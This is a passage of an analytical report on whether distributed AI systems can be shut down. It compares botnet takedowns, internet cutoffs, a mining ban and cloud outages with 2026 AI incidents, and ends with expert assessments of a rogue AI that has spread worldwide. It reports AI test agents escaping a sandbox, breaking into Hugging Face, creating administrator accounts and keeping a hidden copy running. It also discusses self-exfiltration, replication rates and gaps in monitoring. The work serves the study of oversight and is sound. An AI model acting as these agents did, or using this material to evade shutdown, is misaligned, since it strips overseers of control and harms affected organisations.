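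Rebuilding the botnet took longer than restarting its servers. CenturyLink's *Emotet Redux* (2022) describes a steady set of control servers from November, but no sizeable group of bots until mid-January 2022. The Hacker News' *Emotet botnet malware* (2022) reports that by March researchers had counted about 130,000 bots since the return, compared with at least 1.6 million infected devices before the takedown. The operation kept Emotet offline for almost ten months, and more than a year after the takedown the botnet had regained only about 8% of its former size.

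An AI model's equivalent of the surviving code would be a stored copy of its weights, which an uninstall command sent to the running replicas would not reach.

### Qakbot, 2023

The August 2023 takedown of the Qakbot botnet also worked through infrastructure that the infected computers shared. The FBI gained access to it and redirected the botnet's traffic through FBI servers, which sent the infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports actions in seven countries, more than 700,000 infected computers and the seizure of about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

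The 700,000 figure overstates how many machines the FBI cleaned. Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) explains that the figure comes from the criminals' database of infections from July 2019 to August 2023. Many of those computers had probably left the botnet before the takedown. On the day of the announcement, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the authorities were removing Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers.

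Stopping a network doesn't necessarily stop the activity it was used for. An indictment described by the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the people behind Qakbot kept attacking companies after their botnet was shut down. They allegedly tricked employees into giving them access, and continued until at least January 2025. An AI agent with a task to complete might also be able to switch to a different model or service if officials shut down only one.

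### Sality, 2026

Sality, the other botnet that had seemed highly resilient in 2013, had been running since 2003. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that disrupting some parts of such a network doesn't necessarily bring down the rest.

CrowdStrike carried out the takedown of the Sality botnet on 31 August 2026 with law enforcement agencies. Sality consisted of two networks that could not communicate with each other, so defenders had to disrupt both. In each network, every bot had a limited list of *super peers*, infected machines that anyone on the internet could contact. The bots checked every 40 minutes whether these machines were still online. CrowdStrike used the checks to remove real super peers from the lists and insert its own servers. It targeted the super peers first because they connected the other bots. Bots behind firewalls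 lost their lists when they next contacted one of CrowdStrike's servers.

Super peers are the hubs of the network, so this was the kind of targeted attack that percolation theory supports. It also used the botnet's own maintenance routine to shut it down. The operator of an AI service could similarly make its load balancers treat every replica as failed, though this would only stop new requests from reaching the replicas.

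At the same time, authorities blocked the web addresses from which bots downloaded new files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists action against domains in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that the law enforcement work behind the operation dated back to 2017.

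The operation cut off just over 15,000 infected machines. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) gives Europol's figure for the botnet's lifetime as 11 million internet addresses. Kapko seems to have misread this figure as more than 11 million devices, but one machine can use many addresses over the years. The Sofia Globe article puts the botnet's peak at up to one million machines. If that is right, Sality had lost about 98% of its machines before the takedown, probably because people replaced or cleaned old computers.

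It's too early to know how long the effect will last. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* notes that police announced no arrests and that the operator might try to rebuild the botnet. The isolated machines still contain whatever malware Sality had already installed.

Sality's operator had no practical way to update the software on infected machines, so any weakness in it was permanent. This gave CrowdStrike an advantage that officials are unlikely to have against an AI service. Companies update AI services often, so a method that stops one this month may not work next month.

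### Cutting a country off from the internet

Governments that shut down the internet usually have a much easier task than police who take down botnets, because the companies that carry traffic across the border need the government's permission to operate.

Egypt's government ordered its internet providers to disconnect during the protests of January 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the main providers withdrew their routes, the announcements that other networks use to reach them. Renesys, a company that monitored these announcements, saw about 3,500 routes disappear within about 20 minutes, roughly nine-tenths of the country's total. One provider, Noor, which served the Egyptian stock exchange, stayed connected until 31 January. Cables that crossed Egypt between Europe and Asia kept carrying traffic. The government restored access on 2 February.

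Iran took about a day to disconnect its networks from the internet in November 2019, and many domestic services, including banking, kept running on the country's internal network. In January 2026, it cut almost all traffic within hours. NetBlocks, a group that measures internet access, put connectivity at about 1% of its normal level. Some people stayed online through Starlink satellite terminals, which don't depend on Iranian networks.

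National internet shutdowns isolate a country without halting its computers, so an AI data centre there could keep working. Replicas abroad would lose only their users in that country.

The few connections that survived matter more for AI than for censorship. A government trying to stop protesters from organising can tolerate a few people with satellite terminals, but an AI agent could send instructions over a single surviving link, or someone could use it to copy a set of weights. Copying a large model over a slow connection might take days.

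### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin *miners* are computers that compete to add new groups of transactions, called *blocks*, to the currency's shared record. Mining takes much more hardware and electricity than running one of the ordinary Bitcoin nodes counted earlier, so it is more comparable to AI.

In May 2021, when China had more than 40% of the world's Bitcoin mining power, its government announced a crackdown on mining. Provinces closed large mining sites over the following weeks. By early July, worldwide mining power had fallen to about half of its May peak, but by December it had roughly recovered.

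Bitcoin kept working throughout. The loss slowed it at first, since half the mining power takes twice as long on average to produce a block. But the software automatically adjusts the mining difficulty after every 2,016 blocks, normally about two weeks. In early July, it lowered the difficulty by about 28%, the largest reduction in Bitcoin's history. This brought the speed back towards normal months before the missing machines were running again.

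Many of the machines went abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that by August 2021 the United States had about 35% of the world's mining power and Kazakhstan about 18%. Its estimate for China dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to about 22% in September. Such a large industry is unlikely to have been rebuilt in a month. Cambridge's researchers thought it more likely that some miners had stayed in China and temporarily hidden their location.

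Even a powerful government acting on its own territory removed only about half of the network, and it may not have removed every machine there. Miners could pack their equipment into containers and move it to countries with cheap electricity and no ban. Owners of AI chips could in principle do the same, but a large AI model also needs fast connections between the chips, and few buildings are ready to supply a whole cluster with power and cooling.

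### Two outages with a single cause

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud service made many websites and apps unavailable. Amazon traced the fault to DynamoDB, a database service in its Northern Virginia region. Other programs find the database by looking up its name in the internet's address directory, the *domain name system*. Two automated processes that updated the database's entry interfered with each other and left it empty. The database was still there, but programs couldn't find it to open new connections.

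Many customers had spread their services over several data centres in the region so that they could survive the loss of any one. This didn't help, because all the data centres relied on the same directory entry. The automation couldn't repair the error it had caused, so engineers had to restore the entry by hand. The database was reachable again in under three hours, but customers couldn't start new virtual servers normally for about 14 hours.

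Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy during the outage. Disabling an AI system's control plane may therefore fail to stop the system, because the service can't start replacements but existing replicas may continue indefinitely. A control plane is much more useful for a shutdown if it works and officials can use it to send a stop command. Disabling it could still help as a first step, since replicas stopped afterward would not be replaced until someone repaired the control plane.

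Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 affected even more widely distributed machines. The company handles traffic for millions of websites from data centres in hundreds of cities. A change to permissions on one of its databases doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. Cloudflare's systems distributed the file across the network, where it exceeded a limit in the traffic-handling software and crashed it. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all systems were back to normal after nearly six.

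ChatGPT was among the services that became hard to reach. Its models were presumably still running in their own data centres but isolated from users, to whom the outage looked like a shutdown.

Cloudflare's hundreds of locations protected it against a fire or a power cut in one city, but not against a common-cause failure such as a file that reached all of them. Both companies set out to fix the faults involved, so officials could not rely on the same faults to stop a system in an emergency.

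### Simultaneous cuts and shared parts

The table compares six of the cases. The meaning of recovery differs between rows, because the Egyptian government and the two cloud companies restored their own systems, while Emotet's operators and the miners recovered against the authorities' wishes.

| Case | What stopped | What kept running | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Criminals' contact with nearly all active bots | More than two-thirds of the infections | None reported in the first weeks |
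| Emotet, 2021 | Control servers, then the bots | TrickBot, which later reinstalled Emotet | Almost 10 months to return, at a much smaller size |
| Egypt, 2011 | About nine-tenths of routes | Computers inside the country and a few connections | 5 days |
| Mining ban, 2021 | About half of worldwide mining power | The other half | About 6 months |
| Amazon, 2025 | Access to one regional database | Virtual servers already running | About 14 hours |
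| Cloudflare, 2025 | Software handling web traffic | The websites' own servers | 3 to 6 hours |

Stopping every part at once mattered most where the remaining parts could restore what was lost. Bots that Rossow and colleagues isolated one at a time recovered with help from their neighbours. Egypt's providers did not need to disconnect within the same minute, because a provider still online could not reconnect the others against their will. China closed its mines over several weeks. Acting faster might have prevented some owners from moving their equipment before an inspector arrived, but it would probably have made little difference to the machines that left the country later.

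Targeting a shared part reduced the number of cuts needed to stop a system much more than coordination did. One directory entry was enough in Amazon's case, and one file in Cloudflare's. The police operations against Emotet and Qakbot also depended on a shared part, because police used the criminals' own control systems against them. By the earlier formula, this should be far more effective than making many separate cuts.

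The number of countries in an operation is a poor measure of how many cuts it made to the network. Twelve countries took part in the action against GameOver Zeus, but some partners mainly helped with the investigation or with cleaning infected computers, and the substitute server could receive requests from bots anywhere. The Sality operation combined action in four countries with technical measures that disrupted bots around the world.

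Shared parts are less useful for shutting down a system if the people who control them refuse to cooperate. Police had to break into Emotet's servers, whereas Amazon's engineers already had access to their own. In this respect, an official AI service is more like Amazon's, and a stolen copy run by criminals is more like Emotet.

### People who rebuild and software that reroutes

In several of these cases, people rebuilt the systems. Emotet's operators took almost ten months to reappear, and the miners took about six months to restore the lost computing power. The AI serving software that Sun and colleagues tested resumed after 11 seconds. An AI system with working replicas and automatic failover might therefore leave officials no time to find the remaining copies, rather than the months that human recovery times would suggest.

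The comparison with people is more useful once the spare machines run out. Failover software can move work only to hardware it already has permission to use. After that, somebody has to obtain more machines, electricity and accounts, as the miners did. An AI agent that could rent servers might do the paperwork faster than a person, but it couldn't speed up the installation of a power connection or the shipping of equipment. The mining ban suggests that these physical steps can take months even when the owners have plenty of money and a strong reason to hurry.

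Emotet's ten-month absence is harder to interpret, because its operators may have needed that time to rebuild or may have been waiting for police attention to fade. Only the time spent rebuilding would help estimate how long an automated system would take to recover. A sizeable group of bots appeared within about two months of the new control servers starting up, and that may be the better estimate of the technical delay.

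People also have options that ordinary rerouting software lacks. Qakbot's alleged leaders abandoned their botnet and changed their methods, whereas a load balancer can only choose among the replicas it knows about. AI agents that write code and look for other ways to finish a task fall somewhere between people and rerouting software. Bitcoin combines recovery by software with recovery by people. Its software adjusted to the lost mining power within weeks, which gave the mining machines' owners time to find new sites.

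### Which attempts become public

These cases are a biased sample of all attempts to stop a distributed system. Much of the evidence on botnets comes from police forces and companies describing their own successes, and they have little reason to announce failed operations. They also tend to report large totals, such as the number of Qakbot infections over four years or the number of addresses that Sality ever used.

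Dramatic comebacks also attract attention. Emotet's return was news because it had been called the world's most dangerous malware, while a small botnet that came back after a takedown might go unnoticed. Botnets that fade away without a police operation rarely get their own report. Sality shrank from as many as a million machines to about 15,000 largely out of public view, although this decline removed far more bots than the final operation did.

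The study by Rossow and colleagues is less selective, since it covered every peer-to-peer botnet known to be active at the time, including those nobody had tried to stop. But they tested methods of disruption on a small scale and did not carry out full takedowns, so their results can't be used to calculate a success rate either.

Records of cloud outages are biased in a different way. Amazon and Cloudflare published detailed explanations because millions of people had noticed the failures. When a backup works as intended, customers notice nothing and the company usually has no reason to write about it. Counting famous outages would therefore exaggerate how often a single fault defeats redundancy. Estimating the chance that a shutdown succeeds requires the total number of attempts, which nobody has published for any of the four kinds of case.

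## AI systems that had to be stopped in 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This case involved AI models themselves, rather than stand-ins such as botnets and Bitcoin miners. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) call the forced withdrawal the government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations up to that time.

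### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told officials on the evening of 11 June that it had found a way past the safeguards.

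Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, a source there told Axios. Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export control directive that took effect immediately. Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m. Amazon, which also sold access through its cloud, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

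The directive barred only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States. Stopping the whole service was therefore easier than stopping part of it. The government seems to have wanted this result. Anthropic's chief executive told the commerce secretary that the order meant taking the models offline, and the secretary replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

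The withdrawal of the model, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, took less than five hours from the directive. It reached Amazon's cloud in about four hours, whereas the routing fix of September 2025 had not fully reached it after twelve days.

The number of replicas hardly mattered, because Anthropic controlled access to all the official ones. It needed help from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all offered Fable 5 on their clouds, but this took only a handful of requests to willing partners. Anthropic objected to the directive but obeyed it. If it had refused, officials would have had to approach each cloud company themselves.

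### What the withdrawal left in place

In the terms used earlier, the directive isolated the model from its users but did not halt or erase it. Anthropic kept the weights and probably kept running the model internally, since over the next two weeks it trained a new safeguard and tested it against Amazon's technique. The directive allowed this as long as no foreign national had access.

Restoring access took much longer than withdrawing it and happened in stages. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations but kept Fable 5 off the market. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, with the cloud companies to follow. A US official told Axios that two government bodies had rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate, and that agency heads then gradually approved the later ones.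 The new safeguard blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover the decision about when a system may run again.

It is less clear how much danger the withdrawal removed. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the only working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter. An administration official, however, told Axios that other models fell short of Mythos. If Anthropic is right, anyone who wanted to repeat the attack could have switched to another model the same evening.

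### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. According to an investigation that Perez cites, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity on the company's internal network. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided the test did not need to stop.

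On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had reached the internet and were leaving one another messages again. The responders had cut a shared link but left the agents free to run, and the agents soon replaced it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders of the response hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating.

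The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July a separate alert went off at OpenAI, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI thus traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face's announcement, a week after the intrusion ended and 23 days after the first alert.

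Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't halt the agents, because it didn't know whose machines they were running on. OpenAI owned the machines but didn't connect its agents with the attack. The agents kept running, and from 13 to 19 July they worked their way into OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Deciding to stop them took 22 days from the first alert, far longer than the hours it took to begin the shutdown.

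### A copy that OpenAI missed

Finishing the shutdown took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running the family of models mainly responsible and locked its weights. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

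OpenAI was well placed to find every running copy. It owned the machines, had full authority over them and had brought in outside security experts, yet one running copy was missing from its list for six days. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a complete inventory is hard to guarantee even inside one company. Outsiders looking for copies on other people's computers would presumably do worse.

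OpenAI didn't erase the models either. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies it found in their original locations.

### Pausing before anyone is sure

On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since made pausing the default. An AI monitor now reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Axios reports that responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually happen without human involvement.

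A thirty-minute response would have been fast enough in July, because about 19 hours passed between the agents finding working logins for Hugging Face and first extracting secret data from its servers. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, and a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect.

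The rule is useful only if an alert comes. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Twenty of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in all ten.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

These two cases became famous, so they are weak evidence of how often people manage to stop AI systems. Perez looked for broader evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions and applied those questions to the other 1,400.

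Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded every incident without seeing the other's answers. They recorded whether the AI system was central to the harm, what stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements using rules set in advance and decided the hard cases himself. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

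Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80%. In the other 241, companies decided to stop it themselves in 76 cases, government agencies stopped it in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cutoffs built into the system stopped it in only 32.

Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm and has no category for attempts that failed, so the 80% is not a failure rate for shutdowns. For example, a security robot that ran into a child in a shopping mall counts as not stopped, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. The categories separate cases where somebody could have stopped the system but didn't (340 of the 972) from cases where a stop was possible in principle but something was missing (the other 632). OpenAI's decision on 27 June, which came too late for this data, would probably belong in the first group.

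Legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 and technical means in the other 126. The proportions depend heavily on how independently the system acts.

| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an output for people to act on, or reacts to a momentary condition | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

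The last row is the most relevant to AI agents, but only 6 of its 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. In one of the vehicle cases, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky. The car lacked the technology to recognise the danger in time, a problem unrelated to reaching many copies of a system at once.

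The larger figure for missing authority also depends on how Perez classified harm from fake images and similar content spread through platforms. Perez counted this harm as a legal gap, although, according to the coding rules, no one can reliably screen such content beforehand. Classifying it as a technical problem would move many cases to the other column.

The coding of the cases is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. They were also less consistent about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

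The database also misses some successes, because a company that quietly stops a system before it does any damage may never appear in it. It contains only two cases in which Perez thinks a system resisted being stopped: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first corrections. The study gives good reason to think institutions stop AI systems more often than built-in switches do, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a shutdown of a widely replicated model is to work.

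### Agents on blockchains and sealed hardware

Anthropic and OpenAI could stop their models because they controlled the machines or had contracts with the firms that did. Some developers are building agents that no company could stop this way.

A *blockchain* is a record that many independent computers keep jointly, as Bitcoin's nodes do. Some blockchains run small programs, called *smart contracts*, that even their authors generally can't remove. Sealed hardware, or a *trusted execution environment*, is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. An AI agent can keep the keys to its money there, out of reach of the person who launched it.

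*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents have their own digital wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to raise money, and create successor agents. Observers have documented both survival and extinction under market pressure. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) cites Venice.ai, a service that sells access to AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. An agent can therefore already pay for a model without a login that somebody could cancel.

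Smart contracts can also be hard to stop. In 2016, halting one called The DAO took a disputed change to the entire network it ran on. Although this was a single change, many people who ran the network's computers had to agree to it.

The rest of both papers is openly speculative. Hu and Fangting imagine agents that keep trading after their owners die, and present a fictional technical standard dated 2035 that would require each agent to have a human heir. Hu and Long built a website where people write instructions for an agent to follow after they die, but the site only simulates the agents.

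Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

1. The agent runs on a sponsor's accounts and stops when the sponsor cancels them.
2. It earns enough to pay its own costs, but still stops if its host shuts it down.
3. It starts new copies on other machines faster than anyone removes them. This is the condition *b* > *d* from the race between copying and removal.
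4. It also changes its own code and methods when platforms try to block it.

Qu and colleagues consider the fourth level a near-term possibility, though in April 2026 they found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. One agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. Another system costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would have $32 a week left over and would need more than five weeks to save enough to run a second copy for its first week. Copies made at that rate would be easy to shut down faster than they appeared, but better models could earn more, and running costs are falling.

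Even an agent on a blockchain depends on money and services that people can cut off. It has to pay for computing and storage, and a developer who shares its wallet can empty it. The companies that issue *stablecoins*, digital money tied to an ordinary currency, can freeze the agent's funds. Websites can refuse to list it, and data services can refuse to supply it. Hu and Fangting compare these measures to quarantine, because the agent's contract stays on the blockchain. An agent that runs out of money stops running, but anyone can revive it with a new payment, even decades later.

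The owner of a machine with sealed hardware can still shut down an agent running on it by switching off the power, even though the owner can't inspect the agent or take its keys. The agent survives only if it has a copy elsewhere, or can start one there with access to the same keys.

The thousands of computers that store the agent's contract protect it from shutdown less than they seem to. A large language model needs far too much computation to run as a smart contract, so the agent has to rent ordinary processors or pay someone who owns them for the model's answers. How hard the agent is to stop depends mainly on how many of these sellers would accept its money, and how many of them officials can find and persuade to refuse.

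## Expert assessments: stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on machines that OpenAI owned and could switch off. A system with copies in many countries, on machines whose owners never agreed to run it, would be much harder to stop. Nobody has had to stop such a system, so the evidence consists of expert judgements about a hypothetical one.

Public worry about such a system grew in 2026. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. In October, Anthropic warned of AI-run botnets that would have "no centralised point to shut off", according to *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News,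 2026). One expert saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning.

### Shutting down the internet

The most detailed assessment comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an AI system that has copies around the world, can function without people to maintain its machines, and poses an imminent threat to the US government or to humanity. The paper covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

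One such measure is to shut down the internet, which would stop the system from spreading further and its copies from working together. This would split the system without halting it, because each copy could keep running. Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet.

The first option is to withdraw routes, as Egypt's providers did in 2011. A worldwide version would begin with the *Tier 1* providers, whose networks form the internet's backbone. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would probably become unreachable. This plan assumes that the American government could control almost all of these providers at the same time, whereas Egypt's government had power over the providers in one country. But nobody publishes a list of Tier 1 providers, and most of them are probably based outside the United States.

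The plan also assumes that the AI system couldn't find useful routes through the networks that remained. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, and all of them would have to withdraw their routes to make it completely unreachable. Monitoring software might detect the withdrawals and reverse them automatically.

A newer security system lets networks check a cryptographic certificate before they trust a route, so whoever controls the certificates could make other networks reject the backbone providers' routes. Having a way to affect many networks at once makes a shutdown much more likely to work, but few networks use the system. In a 2022 survey of organisations that had committed to better routing security, only 15% had reviewed or tested early versions of it.

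The second way is to disable the domain name system, the directory that programs use to look up numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks this might be easier than withdrawing routes. However, each root server is a group of machines, and the shutdown would have to reach all of the nearly 2,000 machines in these groups.

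Redundancy defeats this plan too, because many other servers keep copies of the directory and most lookups would keep working for about a day. The AI system also might not need the directory. Unlike the software affected by Amazon's outage in 2025, it could store the numerical addresses it needs in advance.

The third way is to disconnect equipment. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 *internet exchange points*, or more than 1,500 by another count, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disconnecting everything would take nearly unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites worldwide. Vermeer considers this probably infeasible today, even under the most optimistic assumptions about resources and international cooperation.

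However, a few exchanges, in cities such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, carry a disproportionate share of internet traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt "a significant majority" of traffic. Some would continue over satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large internet companies.

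Vermeer doesn't calculate how much of the disrupted traffic would find another way through, as it could at the border networks discussed earlier.

Slowing the internet would hinder copying more than coordination. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte. Copying them takes about four hours at the average speed in the INTELLECT-2 experiment. At 1% of that speed it would take 16 days, but a short message between two agents would still arrive in a fraction of a second.

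None of the three methods would remove any copies. People would have to find and delete the copies while working with little or no internet access, and the shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services and other essential systems.

### Electromagnetic pulses and hunter programs

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive an attack that destroyed the power grids people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

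Another option is to release software that spreads from machine to machine to stop the AI system. It could use up the computing resources the system needs or, as a *hunter/killer* program, find and delete the copies. A hunter could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system might have to use whatever hardware it could find. But a program with enough freedom to defeat a capable AI system might itself be hard to control. Hunters that spread over the internet would also have to finish before any internet shutdown, and Vermeer suggests using hunters first and then shutting down the internet.

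Vermeer finds such programs more promising than the other options, but highly speculative. He concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable against a system that has already spread worldwide, and recommends preparing a response with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing such a spread.

### Deciding what to shut down

A shutdown also depends on officials knowing what they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

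In the first half, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible, and their preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI acting on its own, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

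The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could lose officials the help they needed most.

A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. That delay seems realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the intrusion ended. If each copy of a system made a new one every two days on average and nobody removed any, the number of copies would grow about 33-fold in a week.

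Officials could start on measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But the players had no list of what to unplug first, and they doubted that the government could coordinate a large shutdown with the companies that owned the equipment. Some players also wanted AI development to continue so they could use AI for defence, which would be difficult if the shutdown included the data centres it needed.

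By the second half of the exercise, many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence of how likely it is that a real system could be stopped, because the scenario's premise was that the agents were already almost everywhere. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would need to know.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a player's account of a different exercise, in which the players took the more drastic step of unplugging AI servers worldwide. This took them a few months, and by then a highly intelligent system was hiding on a few computers. The players agreed that they had probably lost, because they believed that a system with so little hardware could still outwit everyone else.

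### Matching the response to the spread

Gruetzemacher divides the measures for containing an AI system into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Within each class, the measures for a system that resists control differ from those for an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene.

| Class | What officials disrupt | If the system resists control | If it is an accident |
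|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system | Automatic kill switches and human checks |
| 1 | Networks and groups of data centres | Network shutdowns and loss of computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2 | Power and other critical infrastructure | Shutdown despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

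For accidents, Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Against a system that resists, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. They should use a class of measures only if the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measures would. Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so they make sense only against an extreme threat.

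Gruetzemacher doubts that an emergency would grow gradually from one data centre to two or three. If closing one isn't enough, the system probably already has copies in many places or consists of many agents working together, and the response has to become much larger all at once.

This jump may be smaller than the number of data centres suggests, though. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from several companies' clouds with a few requests. The more important jump is probably from machines whose owners will cooperate to machines whose owners don't know what is running on them.

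Before that happens, there may be a short period when a system has escaped its developer's control but still depends on a few identifiable machines. Gruetzemacher calls this the *self-exfiltration window*. It matters because removing every copy becomes less likely as the system spreads. If each copy makes a new one every two days and lasts three days on average before it is removed, one copy becomes ten in about two weeks, and the chance that all copies are eventually removed falls from 67% to 1.7%.

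Gruetzemacher thinks that, without major new regulation, AI developers are probably the only ones who could stop a resisting system before it requires more than Class 0 measures. Officials might not know about the system by then.

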